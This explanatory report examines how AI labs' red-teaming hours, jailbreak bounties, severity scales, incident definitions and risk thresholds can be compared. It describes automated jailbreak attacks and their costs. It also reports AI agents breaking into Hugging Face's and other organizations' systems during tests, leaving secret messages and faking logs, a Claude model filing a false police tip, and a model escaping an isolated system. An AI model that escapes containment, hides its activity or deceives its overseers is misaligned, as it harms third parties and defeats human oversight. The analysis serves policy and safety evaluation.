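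The formula also depends on every hour being equally likely to produce a jailbreak, which is rarely true. Suppose 400 testers work 12.5 hours each, but only ten of them can break the safeguards, and those ten need 100 hours per jailbreak on average. Together the ten work just 125 hours, so there is a 29% chance that nobody finds a jailbreak. If that happens, the lab would report 5,000 hours without one, which gives a bound of one jailbreak per 1,667 hours. A skilled attacker would be about 17 times faster. If the same ten people had worked all 5,000 hours, they would have found about 50 jailbreaks.

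Learning causes a similar problem. If a jailbreak takes any competent tester 40 hours to work out, 400 people working separately for 12.5 hours each will all stop too early, while ten people working for 500 hours each will all find it. But large groups are better at finding weaknesses that depend on an unusual idea. If one person in 100 would quickly think of it, a group of 400 has a 98% chance of including such a person, compared with 10% for a group of ten.

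Money affects who does the testing and when they stop. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes a 2025 programme that offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak. If finding one takes 1,000 hours on average, the prize is worth at most $25 an hour, before allowing for the risk that someone else finds one first. Many security experts can earn more elsewhere, so an unclaimed bounty might only show that the best people didn't try for long. Testers paid by the hour don't have this reason to stop, but they may have less reason to persist with a difficult attack.

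The testers' access also matters. OpenAI let UK AISI see the design of GPT-5's monitoring system and the reasoning of its monitor models, which ordinary users can't see. The institute found one jailbreak that got past every layer, and OpenAI was fixing it when it published the card. If testers with this much help had found nothing, that would have been better evidence of strong safeguards than outsiders finding nothing in the same number of hours. Because they had this help, their success doesn't show how quickly an outsider would succeed. OpenAI argued that someone developing this jailbreak in practice would have set off many warnings and eventually lost their account. The 3/*T* bound doesn't account for this, since it assumes that attackers can keep trying.

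Finally, the hours have to be spent on the same target. If a lab spreads 5,000 hours evenly over five kinds of danger and finds nothing, the bound for each is one find per 333 hours instead of one per 1,667. If the lab changes its safeguards partway through, the hours before and after the change can't be combined either, because the earlier ones were spent on a system that no longer exists.

### When software does the testing

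Automation makes an hour even harder to interpret. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes UK AISI staff using an algorithm to send thousands of prompts to a chatbot until it gave a recipe for a lethal mixture. The institute's red team also got hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. Those six hours aren't comparable with the hours in the GPT-5 card. If five people had worked on the attack throughout, they would have done 30 hours of work, plus whatever their software did.

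Counting attempts instead of hours doesn't make red-teaming efforts comparable. Suppose a person tries 20 prompts an hour and a program tries 5,000. In one hour, the program tries as many prompts as the person would in 250 hours, but its tests may reveal less if most are slight variations on a technique that doesn't work.

OpenAI's 200,000 GPU-hours are hard to convert into other measures. If each of Astra's answers takes ten seconds on one chip, the total covers 72 million answers, but at 100 seconds each it covers only 7.2 million. The figure counts the computing used to run Astra, not the models that wrote the attacks. A lab with a larger model that uses more computing per answer would therefore report more GPU-hours for the same number of attempts. Better attack software might lower a lab's total, because the lab would need less computing to find the same weaknesses. OpenAI notes that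 its newer attackers achieve more with a given amount of computing.

Anthropic originally said it wanted an automated red-teaming method that outperformed the combined work of the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. In October 2026, it announced that it had met this goal. It had run bounties on its biological weapons classifiers from 20 April to 11 September, and it gave its automated system the same eight questions and three generations of classifiers. Across these 24 combinations, the system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. It took 24 to 48 hours, while the bounties had taken weeks to months.

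This is strong evidence that the bounties alone were missing serious weaknesses, but it doesn't show how many human hours equal one machine hour. Anthropic's announcement gives the elapsed time but not the number of attempts, the amount of computing or how much the system could see of the safeguards. The bounty's length is also a poor measure of human effort, because participants could join late, work occasionally or give up. The 24 results overlap, because they come from only eight questions and a technique that worked on one generation of classifiers might well have worked on the next. Anthropic plans to publish more detail.

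The comparison also weakens older claims about safeguards. If software can do in two days what a crowd couldn't do in months, then a long period in which people find no way past a safeguard is little evidence that it will stop attackers who have similar software.

### How serious is a jailbreak?

Counting jailbreaks gives a trick that produces a vague answer the same weight as one that produces a working attack. In September 2026, OpenAI said it was working with industry partners to define a common jailbreak rating system, but it didn't name the partners or describe the system. Anthropic had already published a draft scale for cybersecurity, Cyber Jailbreak Severity, which it was developing with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, according to Quartz (2026). The two efforts may be connected, but neither company said so in its announcement.

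Anthropic's draft scale has five levels, from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. The rating combines scores for:

- capability gain, or how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools;
- breadth, or how many different targets and kinds of attack it works on;
- ease of weaponization, or how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack;
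- discoverability, or how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level, which they can raise but not lower. A jailbreak with no capability gain is always CJS-0. Adding the scores can hide large differences, because a technique that scores the maximum of 4 for capability gain and 0 on the other three has the same total as one that scores 1 on all four. Raising the level helps here, and Anthropic suggests doing so when a narrow or unreliable technique produces something very dangerous, such as a new critical flaw in widely used software.

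A shared scale would let labs and governments discuss a particular jailbreak in the same terms, which is Anthropic's stated aim, but it would be less useful for ranking the labs' safeguards. Anthropic gives the example of a jailbroken model that finds Log4Shell, a flaw that became public in December 2021. The jailbreak would have been serious then because no other tool could find the flaw. Today a jailbreak with the same result would be rated CJS-0 because every scanner can detect the flaw. A lab's ratings could therefore improve from one year to the next because public tools had caught up, even if its safeguards had not improved.

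The same technique could also get a lower rating on a weaker model, which has less to offer an attacker. The lower rating makes sense as a measure of danger, but it doesn't show that the lab protected the model better. The rating also depends on discoverability. A jailbreak scores zero on that axis while a trusted tester keeps it secret and gets the full score once it is public, so a leak can raise the rating even though the model hasn't changed.

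### Effort or results?

The best reason to publish the hours spent on testing is that a null result means little without them. OpenAI reported that the four firms testing Astra found no jailbreaks that met its criteria. The 3/*T* bound would be one find per 13 hours if the firms spent 40 hours in total, but one per 1,333 hours if they spent 4,000. Readers can't tell which is closer. Even a rough figure would help, especially with a description of the testers' skills and access.

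Hours of red-teaming measure effort, which a lab can increase without making the test any harder. A lab that wanted an impressive total could hire hundreds of beginners. If readers judged labs by their hours, a lab with a few excellent testers would look careless.

Labs can avoid this problem by reporting how well their safeguards do against a stated attacker budget. OpenAI did so in one of its tests of Astra, where automated attackers could read the model's replies and adjust their approach. For a budget of *n* attempts, the model succeeds only if it avoids giving unsafe help in all *n*. OpenAI plotted the success rate against the budget, and Astra did better than earlier models.

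A curve like this contains information that a single percentage doesn't. Suppose two models each resist 90% of single attacks. The first has a 10% chance of failing on each attempt, whatever the request, so it withstands ten attempts only 35% of the time (0.9^10). The second always fails on one tenth of requests and never on the rest, so it still resists on 90% of requests however many attempts the attacker gets. The first model is vulnerable to repeated attempts, while the second needs a fix for particular requests.

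Results at a fixed budget still depend on the attackers and on which safeguards are active. OpenAI did not use these attackers to train Astra, but it ran the test without its production safeguards, so the curve describes the model alone rather than the product. If another lab used the same budget with different attack software, its results would not be directly comparable.

Outside testers can avoid this problem by attacking several models in the same way. UKTN's *AI safeguards improving but still vulnerable, report finds* (2025) reported that the time UK AISI needed to find a universal jailbreak had risen from minutes to several hours, roughly a 40-fold increase. If the institute's methods improved over the same period, the 40-fold figure understates how much the safeguards improved.

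FAR.AI measures red-teaming results in dollars. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), it ran the same automated attacks on four models and estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to find a universal jailbreak. For Grok 4.5, a jailbreak that worked in every domain tested cost $58, and one for cyberattacks alone cost $24. Jailbreaking Gemini 3.1 Pro also cost under $300. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and estimated that finding one this way would probably cost more than $14,000.

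Small differences in method are unlikely to explain a gap this large. But the dollar figures depend on FAR.AI's definition of "universal", which is success on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a domain. A technique that worked on seven of eight requests would count, but it wouldn't have won the top prize in Anthropic's contest, which required all eight. The figures are also for an attacker who makes little effort and uses FAR.AI's software. For some models, attackers with expertise could find about ten times as many universal jailbreaks, so a model that is expensive for a beginner to break may be much cheaper for an expert.

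## What counts as an incident?

Besides the failures they look for through red-teaming, labs report failures that nobody planned. Counts of these incidents are hard to compare because an event that is a serious incident under one definition may not count at all under another. In the summer of 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI paused some of its most advanced training for two weeks afterwards, but California officials said the event fell below the threshold for a mandatory report.

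### The legal definitions

California's SB 53 uses the term "critical safety incident". The enacted text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers four kinds of event:

1. Weight theft: someone steals, changes or gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. Catastrophe: harm results from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
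3. Loss of control: a developer loses control of a frontier model, causing death or bodily injury.
4. Deception: a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that "demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

Weight theft or loss of control counts as an incident only if someone is injured, though one person is enough. Under this definition, if a foreign government copied all of a lab's weights and no one got hurt, the lab would not have to report it. Legislators added the injury requirement late in the process. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes made to address opposition, including limiting some categories to events that result in harm.

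A developer has 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

New York's RAISE Act shortens California's 15 days to 72 hours, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. New York's deadline may not always come first, because its reporting period may start later. The governor's signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), counted the 72 hours from when a developer determines that an incident has occurred. If a lab noticed strange logs on 1 March and concluded on 20 March that they showed a critical safety incident, New York's deadline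 would be 23 March under the memo's wording. California's would be 16 March if the lab "discovered" the incident when it saw the logs, but 4 April if it discovered the incident when it reached its conclusion.

The EU AI Act uses the term "serious incident". It means an event in which an AI system directly or indirectly leads to a death, serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU laws that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The Code of Practice sets the deadlines for its signatories:

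- 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure;
- 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of model weights;
- 10 days for a death;
- 15 days for the other harms.

The Act's own list of harms doesn't mention cybersecurity breaches, so the Code is broader on this point. If a signatory's model weights were stolen and no one was injured, the signatory would report the theft to the EU within five days but might never have to report it to California.

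### Definitions used by databases and researchers

In 2024 the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, published definitions that separate AI incidents from AI hazards. An incident is an event that has led to harm, and a hazard is one that could plausibly lead to an incident. For example, it would be a hazard if a model nearly shut down a hospital's computers, and an incident if it did shut them down.

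The AI Incident Database, a public collection of news stories and other reports, counts both alleged harms and alleged near harms to people, property or the environment as incidents if an AI system is implicated. The MIT AI Incident Tracker classifies entries from that database by type of risk and severity. It doesn't collect its own cases, so a rise in incidents in both is only one piece of evidence.

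| Definition | Harm or near miss? | Minimum severity | Link to the AI | Events inside the lab or in tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53: weight theft, loss of control | Harm | One injury | Theft or loss of control must cause the injury | Count |
| SB 53: catastrophe | Harm | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | Model must "materially contribute" | Count |
| SB 53: deception | Either | Materially increased catastrophic risk | Model must deceive its developer | Count, unless the test was designed to elicit the deception |
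| EU AI Act | Harm | "Serious" for most harms | Direct or indirect | Not excluded |
| EU Code of Practice | Harm, or a serious breach of cybersecurity | Same | Reasonable suspicion is enough | Not excluded |
| OECD incident | Harm | None | Direct or indirect | Count, since "development" is covered |
| OECD hazard | Near miss | None | Could plausibly lead to an incident | Same |
| AI Incident Database, MIT tracker | Either | None | AI is "implicated" | Not excluded, but someone has to make them public |

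California's definition excludes deception during a test only if the test was meant to produce it. Press accounts have sometimes suggested that the definition excludes tests in general. The state's report form includes a question about whether the incident involved internal use of a model, and New York's form does too, according to the New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026).

### What the labs call an incident

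The labs use "incident" for events far less serious than those California's law covers. OpenAI repeatedly refers to "the Hugging Face incident" in its account of the safeguards for GPT-6 Astra, but gives no rule for what else would count as an incident.

Anthropic has described similar events in different terms. At a California Assembly hearing on 10 August, transcribed in CalMatters' *Assembly Standing Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection* (2026), Anthropic's Kyla Guru spoke of three incidents in which Claude got into the systems of real organizations during tests. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes things Claude did on real websites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic reports misuse by customers in a separate series, the Threat Intelligence Reports. *AI Transparency Starts With the Audience*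 (Allison-Hope and Wallace, 2026) summarizes the September edition, which covers surveillance, electronic warfare and conventional weapons. Someone who searched only for "incidents" could miss many of these events.

SB 53 requires large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but not how they decide which lesser events to publish.

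Small differences in how labs define an incident can change the count. Guru stressed that Claude hadn't broken out of a sandbox, because an outside firm running the tests had mistakenly left the internet connection open. A definition limited to escapes from a closed environment would include OpenAI's event and none of Anthropic's three, while one covering every unauthorized entry into another organization's systems would include all four.

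Labs also have to decide where one incident ends and another begins. The Hugging Face attack is usually counted as one incident, though it involved more than 17,000 automated actions. Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, reported that about 700 agents took part, and KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a Bloomberg report that three models were involved. Anthropic's three incidents correspond to three organizations. If OpenAI's agents had broken into three companies in the same test run, it isn't clear whether that would have counted as one incident or three.

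### Five events from 2026

The table below applies the definitions to five events. Entries marked "Official" are based on what a state official said. The others are interpretations of the definitions' wording, and the authorities might disagree with them.

| Event | SB 53 | EU Act and Code | OECD | AI Incident Database |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's test agents compromise Hugging Face's systems | Not reportable (official) | Probably reportable under the Code as a cybersecurity breach | Incident | Included |
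| Claude gets into three organizations' systems during tests | Not reportable (official) | Possibly the same | Incident | Included |
| Claude takes unintended actions on real websites, including a false tip to the police | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable | Hazard, or a minor incident | Probably included |
| A customer's misuse of Claude is linked to a surveillance system covering about 25 million SIM cards in Mali | Not reportable | Doubtful, since EU law may not protect the people affected | Incident, if it violated their rights | Probably included |
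| An early version of Claude Mythos breaks out of an isolated system when a researcher challenges it to | Not reportable | Not reportable | Hazard at most | Doubtful |

None of the five would be reportable in California, while the OECD's definition of an incident plausibly covers three or four.

One borderline case is the false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted in July to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (October 2026). The tip was labelled as spam, so it probably did little damage, but the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable". Anthropic described the overall impact of the actions in its October report as minimal, but it suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Under the OECD's definitions, the tip's classification depends on whether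 wasting a little police time is a harm.

Haiku is also one of Anthropic's smaller models and may fall below SB 53's compute threshold. Guru said one of the models in the August cases wasn't a frontier model. California encourages developers to report critical safety incidents involving non-frontier models but doesn't require it, even if someone is killed.

### Was the Hugging Face decision right?

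Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the Office of Emergency Services, told the August hearing that OpenAI's event "did not meet the threshold". He also said the events at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had come to light through voluntary disclosure, not through a legal duty to report. When a legislator asked him about OpenAI, he didn't say which part of the definition the event failed to meet.

The event fairly clearly fell outside three of the four categories. Weight theft and loss of control count only if they cause death or injury, and nobody had reported either. An unsupervised cyberattack is one of the causes listed in the definition of catastrophic risk, but nothing suggests that the damage came near $1 billion.

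Deception is harder to rule out. Mission Local reported that an independent investigation found the agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs. The law excludes only tests designed to make a model deceive its developer. OpenAI's test was designed to measure how well the models could hack, so KQED's report that the law expressly excludes this kind of test seems too broad. The Mythos challenge in the table fits the exclusion better, although Mythos went further than the researcher had asked.

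The decision therefore probably depends on whether the deception showed "materially increased catastrophic risk". Agents that hide their activity and attack an outside company without supervision do seem more dangerous. But OpenAI had switched off safeguards it uses in its products, and one of the models was a prototype for internal use only. The state's conclusion is defensible, but another official could have read the same text and reached the opposite conclusion.

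Legislators and journalists disagree about what the law's definition of a critical safety incident covers, and two labs' lawyers may too. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the hearing that to count, a loss of control would have to foreseeably lead to 50 deaths or serious injuries, or a billion dollars in damage. The text sets that standard for catastrophic risk, but a loss of control that injures even one person is a critical safety incident.

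A spokesperson for the Office of Emergency Services told Mission Local that the law wasn't meant "to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable". Some limit makes sense because officials who receive thousands of minor reports may overlook the important one. But the current limit excluded what Snow called the first publicly confirmed cases of frontier models autonomously compromising uninvolved companies' live systems. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, tests and internal use.

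### Why a safer lab can report more incidents

Anthropic found its three cases only because its staff reviewed about 141,000 logs from their own tests after OpenAI's disclosure in July. Without that review, its public count would have stayed at zero, even though Claude would have done the same things.

OpenAI's event also shows that detecting an incident can depend heavily on who is monitoring. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected the attack to its own testing, according to KQED. A victim with weaker monitoring might never have noticed it.

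The number of incidents a lab publishes can be written as

published incidents = real events × share detected × share published.

Suppose Lab A has 50 events in a year. It detects 80% of them, which is 40, and publishes 90% of those, which is 36. Lab B has 120 events, detects 25% of them, which is 30, and publishes half of those, which is 15. Lab A publishes 2.4 times as many incidents as Lab B, even though Lab B had 2.4 times as many events.

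The same arithmetic affects trends. If Lab B improves its monitoring and detects half of its 120 events the next year, it will publish 30 instead of 15. Newspapers might report that its incidents had doubled, when only its detection had improved.

Labs can measure their detection rate by planting harmless fake events and seeing how many their monitors catch. If Lab A's monitors catch 16 of 20, its detection rate is about 80%, and the true total is probably about 50 events if it found 40. With only 20 planted events, the rate could plausibly be anywhere from 56% to 94%, and the true total anywhere from about 42 to 71. Real events may also be harder to spot than planted ones, particularly if a model is trying to hide them.

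This problem is smaller with narrow definitions. People usually notice a death whether or not a lab has good monitoring, but an odd message on a website may go unnoticed. Counts of very serious incidents are therefore easier to compare in principle, but they are too low to show much about which lab is safer. They also depend on someone discovering that an AI was involved. GovAI also recommends more reliable ways to trace an action back to the agent that took it.

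Disclosing an incident can also expose a lab to investigation. After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general announced an investigation. A rival that kept a similar event to itself might have avoided one. GovAI suggests trying out safe harbors, which would give labs some legal protection for reporting early and honestly.

The absence of published incidents is even harder to interpret. In July, KQED wrote that only OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed containment failures, and warned that silence from Meta, Google DeepMind and others didn't mean they had none. By the August hearing, Meta was on the state's list. In September, Reuters linked OpenAI to an undisclosed incident in May, in which agents had hijacked a German website.

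A high count isn't necessarily a good sign. A lab might attribute a rise to better monitoring when it came from more dangerous models or careless testing. That explanation is more convincing if the lab says what changed in its monitoring and when, and applies the new methods to old logs. Anthropic's review of past tests did something like this for one type of event.

### Incidents per what?

Even if two labs detected and published everything, their totals would need a denominator, some measure of how much their models were used. Suppose that both labs have perfect records and report these figures for a year:

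| | Lab C | Lab D |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | 30 | 12 |
| Agent-hours | 10 million | 2 million |
| Users | 5 million | 6 million |
| Incidents per million agent-hours | 3 | 6 |
| Incidents per million users | 6 | 2 |

Lab C has more incidents in total and per user, but Lab D has twice as many per agent-hour, which is one hour of work by one AI agent. The hourly rate is probably the better measure for unauthorized actions by agents, much as workplace safety statistics relate injuries to hours worked. A rate per user or account makes more sense for misuse by customers.

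The published 2026 figures don't allow even this rough comparison. Anthropic's three cases in 141,000 logs come to one in 47,000. OpenAI's John Lindsay told the August hearing that outside specialists were helping the company go through "billions of agent actions". A log may record thousands of actions, so one attack among billions of actions can't be compared with Anthropic's rate per log.

One in 47,000 may not be the right figure for Anthropic either, because Claude could only reach outside organizations in tests that were connected to the internet. If, say, 300 of the logs came from such tests, the rate would be one in 100. That rate would be a better measure of what Claude does when it has the opportunity, while one in 47,000 measures how common the problem was across all of Anthropic's testing.

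A small lab can have no incidents by chance. At a rate of three incidents per million agent-hours, a lab whose agents worked 100,000 hours in a year would expect 0.3 incidents and have a 74% chance of none (e^−0.3). Having none would be weak evidence that its models were safer than Lab C's.

A rate also leaves out the size of each event. The surveillance system in Mali monitored about 25 million SIM cards, but it would count as one misuse case, the same as a customer who wrote a single fraudulent email.

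### What have labs filed so far?

Very little is public about incident reports to California. The state runs a portal where labs and members of the public can submit them confidentially, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center*. When Bauer-Kahan asked Snow in August whether any had arrived, he said the state was working with OpenAI and Anthropic on their incidents but gave no number. His office had also briefed frontier developers on their duties under SB 53 after the summer's events. Bauer-Kahan said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

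OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face event, according to GovAI. The notification doesn't mean the EU has classified the event as a serious incident. EU rules don't require an independent investigation or require labs to share what they learn with one another. New York's reporting requirement hasn't taken effect yet.

California's first official figures are due from 1 January 2027, when the Office of Emergency Services must begin producing a yearly report. The totals will be anonymous, so they won't help readers compare labs. They will cover only the critical safety incidents that the office has reviewed. It must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review those from the public, so the totals may partly reflect how many public reports it reviews. The total could be zero even in a year when models broke into several companies' systems, because officials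 decided that those events didn't qualify.

California's yearly review of SB 53's definitions doesn't cover "critical safety incident". Singer, Ziosi and colleagues wrote in *Trust but Verify* that California would need to ensure that the government gets enough information on serious incidents. In November, the California governor's office also recommended expanding incident reporting. If the Legislature agrees, the number of reports will probably rise even if the models behave no worse.

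## Can a lab's disclosures be compared with its own earlier ones?

Changes in definitions also affect comparisons within a single lab. If a lab changes a test or a threshold, its models may seem safer or more dangerous than last year's when only the measurement has changed. Labs break their own series in four ways:

- they reword a threshold;
- they retire or replace a test;
- they keep a test but change its settings, such as the grader;
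- they revise a figure after publishing it.

A retired test leaves a visible gap. A new grader is easier to miss because the test keeps its name.

### OpenAI's system cards

In its card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI introduces its main set of challenging conversations by explaining that policies, graders and datasets change over time. It says scores from previous cards that aren't in the new table "should generally not be considered directly comparable" with the latest results.

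A lab's score for the same model can change from one system card to the next. OpenAI says its launch figures describe the version it tested at the time, while the comparison figures in a later card may describe a later version of that model. Suppose a model scores 85% at launch, OpenAI improves it to 90%, and its successor then scores 92%. The successor's card would show a gain of two points, but a reader who compared the two launch cards would find a gain of seven. The two-point gain is more useful to a customer deciding whether to switch models, while the seven-point gain better describes progress between releases.

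OpenAI replaced its older "Standard" safety tests with the challenging conversations because models were scoring close to the maximum. Scores were bound to drop, since the new set consists of past failures. The same model could score 99% on the old tests and 80% on the new ones.

Testing models on past failures can also exaggerate progress. Suppose a model handles each conversation well 90% of the time, at random, and the lab collects the ones that went wrong. If the lab runs the same model on those conversations again, the model will handle about 90% of them well. The lab would be wrong to call this an improvement from zero. It can avoid this mistake by running the old and new models on the collected conversations at the same time, as OpenAI does in its table.

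The card also drops two tests of prompt injection, "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling", because recent models score too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. OpenAI kept the automated attacks it introduced in the GPT-5.6 card, so at least two cards report results on them. Resistance to attacks hidden in outside material rose by less than four points with Astra, from 96.23% to 99.79%, but the failure rate fell about 18-fold, from 3.77% to 0.21%.

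This series may not last much longer. On a related test, in which users try to override instructions that should take priority over theirs, Astra scored 99.99%, which leaves almost no room to show improvement. A successor that failed a tenth as often would score only 0.009 percentage points higher. OpenAI's weapons and hacking tests have the same problem, and the company has retired several of them.

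OpenAI has also changed the Astra card since publishing it on 3 September. On 9 September it renamed the part about models reasoning over how they will be graded, and removed a plot that compared models on an earlier measure. On 22 September it corrected Astra's scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, because it had set up the evaluation wrongly. Scores copied from the card before that correction therefore differ from those copied afterward. OpenAI deserves credit for keeping a public change log, but the log gives only the reason for the correction, not the old and new figures.

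### What happens to an old model's score?

One way to detect a break is to check whether an old model's score changes. METR's "time horizon" is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When METR added longer tasks and removed flawed ones for version 1.1 of the measure, its estimate for the same November 2023 version of GPT-4 fell from about 9 minutes to about 4.

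A change like this affects the trend as well as the old score, so progress can seem faster even though the models are the same. Suppose a model released two years later has a time horizon of four hours under both versions. That is a 27-fold rise from 9 minutes, or a doubling every 5.1 months, but a 60-fold rise from 4 minutes, or a doubling every 4.1 months.

METR's published trend became steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a commentary on the update, puts METR's earlier estimate at a doubling every seven months, or about 3.3-fold growth a year, and the new rate at tenfold a year. The revised tasks don't account for all of the difference, because METR had already suspected that progress sped up in 2024. But a reader who combined old scores for early models with new scores for recent ones would get the wrong trend.

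### From safety levels to risk reports

Anthropic's policy has changed more fundamentally. Under the original version, from September 2023, the company would apply a stricter set of safeguards, called an AI Safety Level (ASL), if a model passed a certain level of ability. Anthropic described ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined until it knew more about models that capable. It activated the ASL-3 safeguards for some models in May 2025.

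Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), in effect from 24 February, replaced this ladder with a requirement to argue that the risks are acceptable. The company now makes that argument in the risk reports it publishes every three to six months. It still uses the name "ASL-3 protections" for some safeguards, but it no longer plans to move its models up to ASL-4.

A reader can't continue the old series by converting the new ratings into ASLs. An ASL described the safeguards a model needed, while a rating such as "low" describes the danger that remains once safeguards are in place. A model could have both ASL-3 safeguards and a "low" rating. If the safeguards got weaker, the rating might rise even though the model's abilities stayed the same.

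Anthropic reworded several thresholds between Version 3.0 and July's Version 3.4.

| Threshold | Version 3.0, February | Version 3.4, July |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons | "Significantly help" people with basic technical training | Same |
| New weapons, amount of help | "Significantly help", for example, a moderately resourced team with expert support | "Functionally substitute" for scarce experts |
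| New weapons, harm | "Far beyond" past catastrophes such as COVID-19 | "Comparable to or worse than" COVID-19 |
| Sabotage by models | Called "High-stakes sabotage opportunities" | Same description, now called "Misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings" |
| AI research | A model could "compress two years" of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, "into a single year" | Models could replace all research staff, or Anthropic must "observe or expect" a doubled rate of progress |

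The new-weapons threshold became stricter in one respect and looser in another. A model that gave a team significant help with something far worse than COVID-19, but couldn't replace a leading specialist, would meet only the February wording. A model that could replace the specialist, but only for a weapon about as harmful as COVID-19, would meet only the July wording. If Anthropic says "not met" under both versions, it is therefore making two different claims about what its models can do.

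Risk reports can also change after publication. In May, METR (2026) published two reviews of the part of Anthropic's February report about automated research, one of the original text and one of the changes it expected Anthropic to make. METR found the evidence in the original report inadequate. Among other problems, Anthropic had based part of its case on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". Later evidence, including METR's own tests of Claude Opus 4.6, persuaded METR to agree with Anthropic that the risk from the model was very low.

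It is hard to tell whether this rating has changed since. METR described the February conclusion as "very low" and the August one as "low". But *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's commentary on the August report, described the rating as staying at "low". Both descriptions could be right if Anthropic changed the rating when it revised the February report. The same commentary noted that Anthropic had worsened its rating for known chemical and biological weapons after finding a gap in its classifiers that had gone unnoticed for eleven months. That change in rating concerned past exposure, so it doesn't imply that the danger began to rise in August.

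### How the AI research threshold changed

Anthropic's February wording was about what a model could do, while the July wording also allows the company to judge its overall rate of progress. A doubling of that rate counts only if it is plausibly due to automation and seems likely to lead to even faster progress.

The baseline changed too. In February, Anthropic compared AI progress with that from 2018 to 2024. By July, it was comparing progress with both the rate it would otherwise expect and the fastest rate it had seen, without much help from AI, over at least three generations of models.

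Suppose computing power and better methods together produced a sixfold gain in an average year from 2018 to 2024, but a ninefold gain a year during the fastest extended period. Two average years would give a 36-fold gain, and two fast years an 81-fold gain. If AI helped Anthropic achieve a 50-fold gain in a year, that would be enough under the February baseline (36-fold) but not under the July one (81-fold).

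On the other hand, the word "expect" in the July wording lets Anthropic declare that it has met the threshold before it has measured a doubling. Whether the threshold became easier or harder to reach therefore depends on how far the two baselines differ and how early Anthropic is willing to rely on a forecast.

### Met or not met in November?

In June, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 was well below the level of the company's human engineers and that the model's abilities were on the expected trend. In the public version of its August report, Anthropic said AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less definite. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the overall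 figure was above two.

*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) describes an 11-week METR study, run from August to October, in which a small team reviewed data on models, computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance.

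The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 when it included other labs' models. In Anthropic's example, in which a normal year brings a ninefold gain, a rate of 1.1 would mean an 11-fold gain in a year and a rate of 2.9 a 585-fold gain. The 81-fold threshold is well inside that range. Outsiders can't do much to narrow the range because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026).

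The same day, 5 November, METR published its review of the August report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July had been low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. From figures in the private report, METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97. With a ninefold baseline, this would mean a 76-fold gain in a year, slightly below the 81-fold gain needed. Still, according to Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026), most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold by July.

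Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 four days later. In the system card, the company said it didn't consider this model to have met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". It also said the model didn't seem close to being able to replace all of the company's research staff.

On 10 November, Anthropic filed *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a draft prospectus for selling shares to the public. Zinner quotes the new determination that Anthropic had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and "what we expect from future models".

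| Date in 2026 | Document | What Anthropic or METR judged | Conclusion on AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Acceleration as of 15 July | Less than a factor of two |
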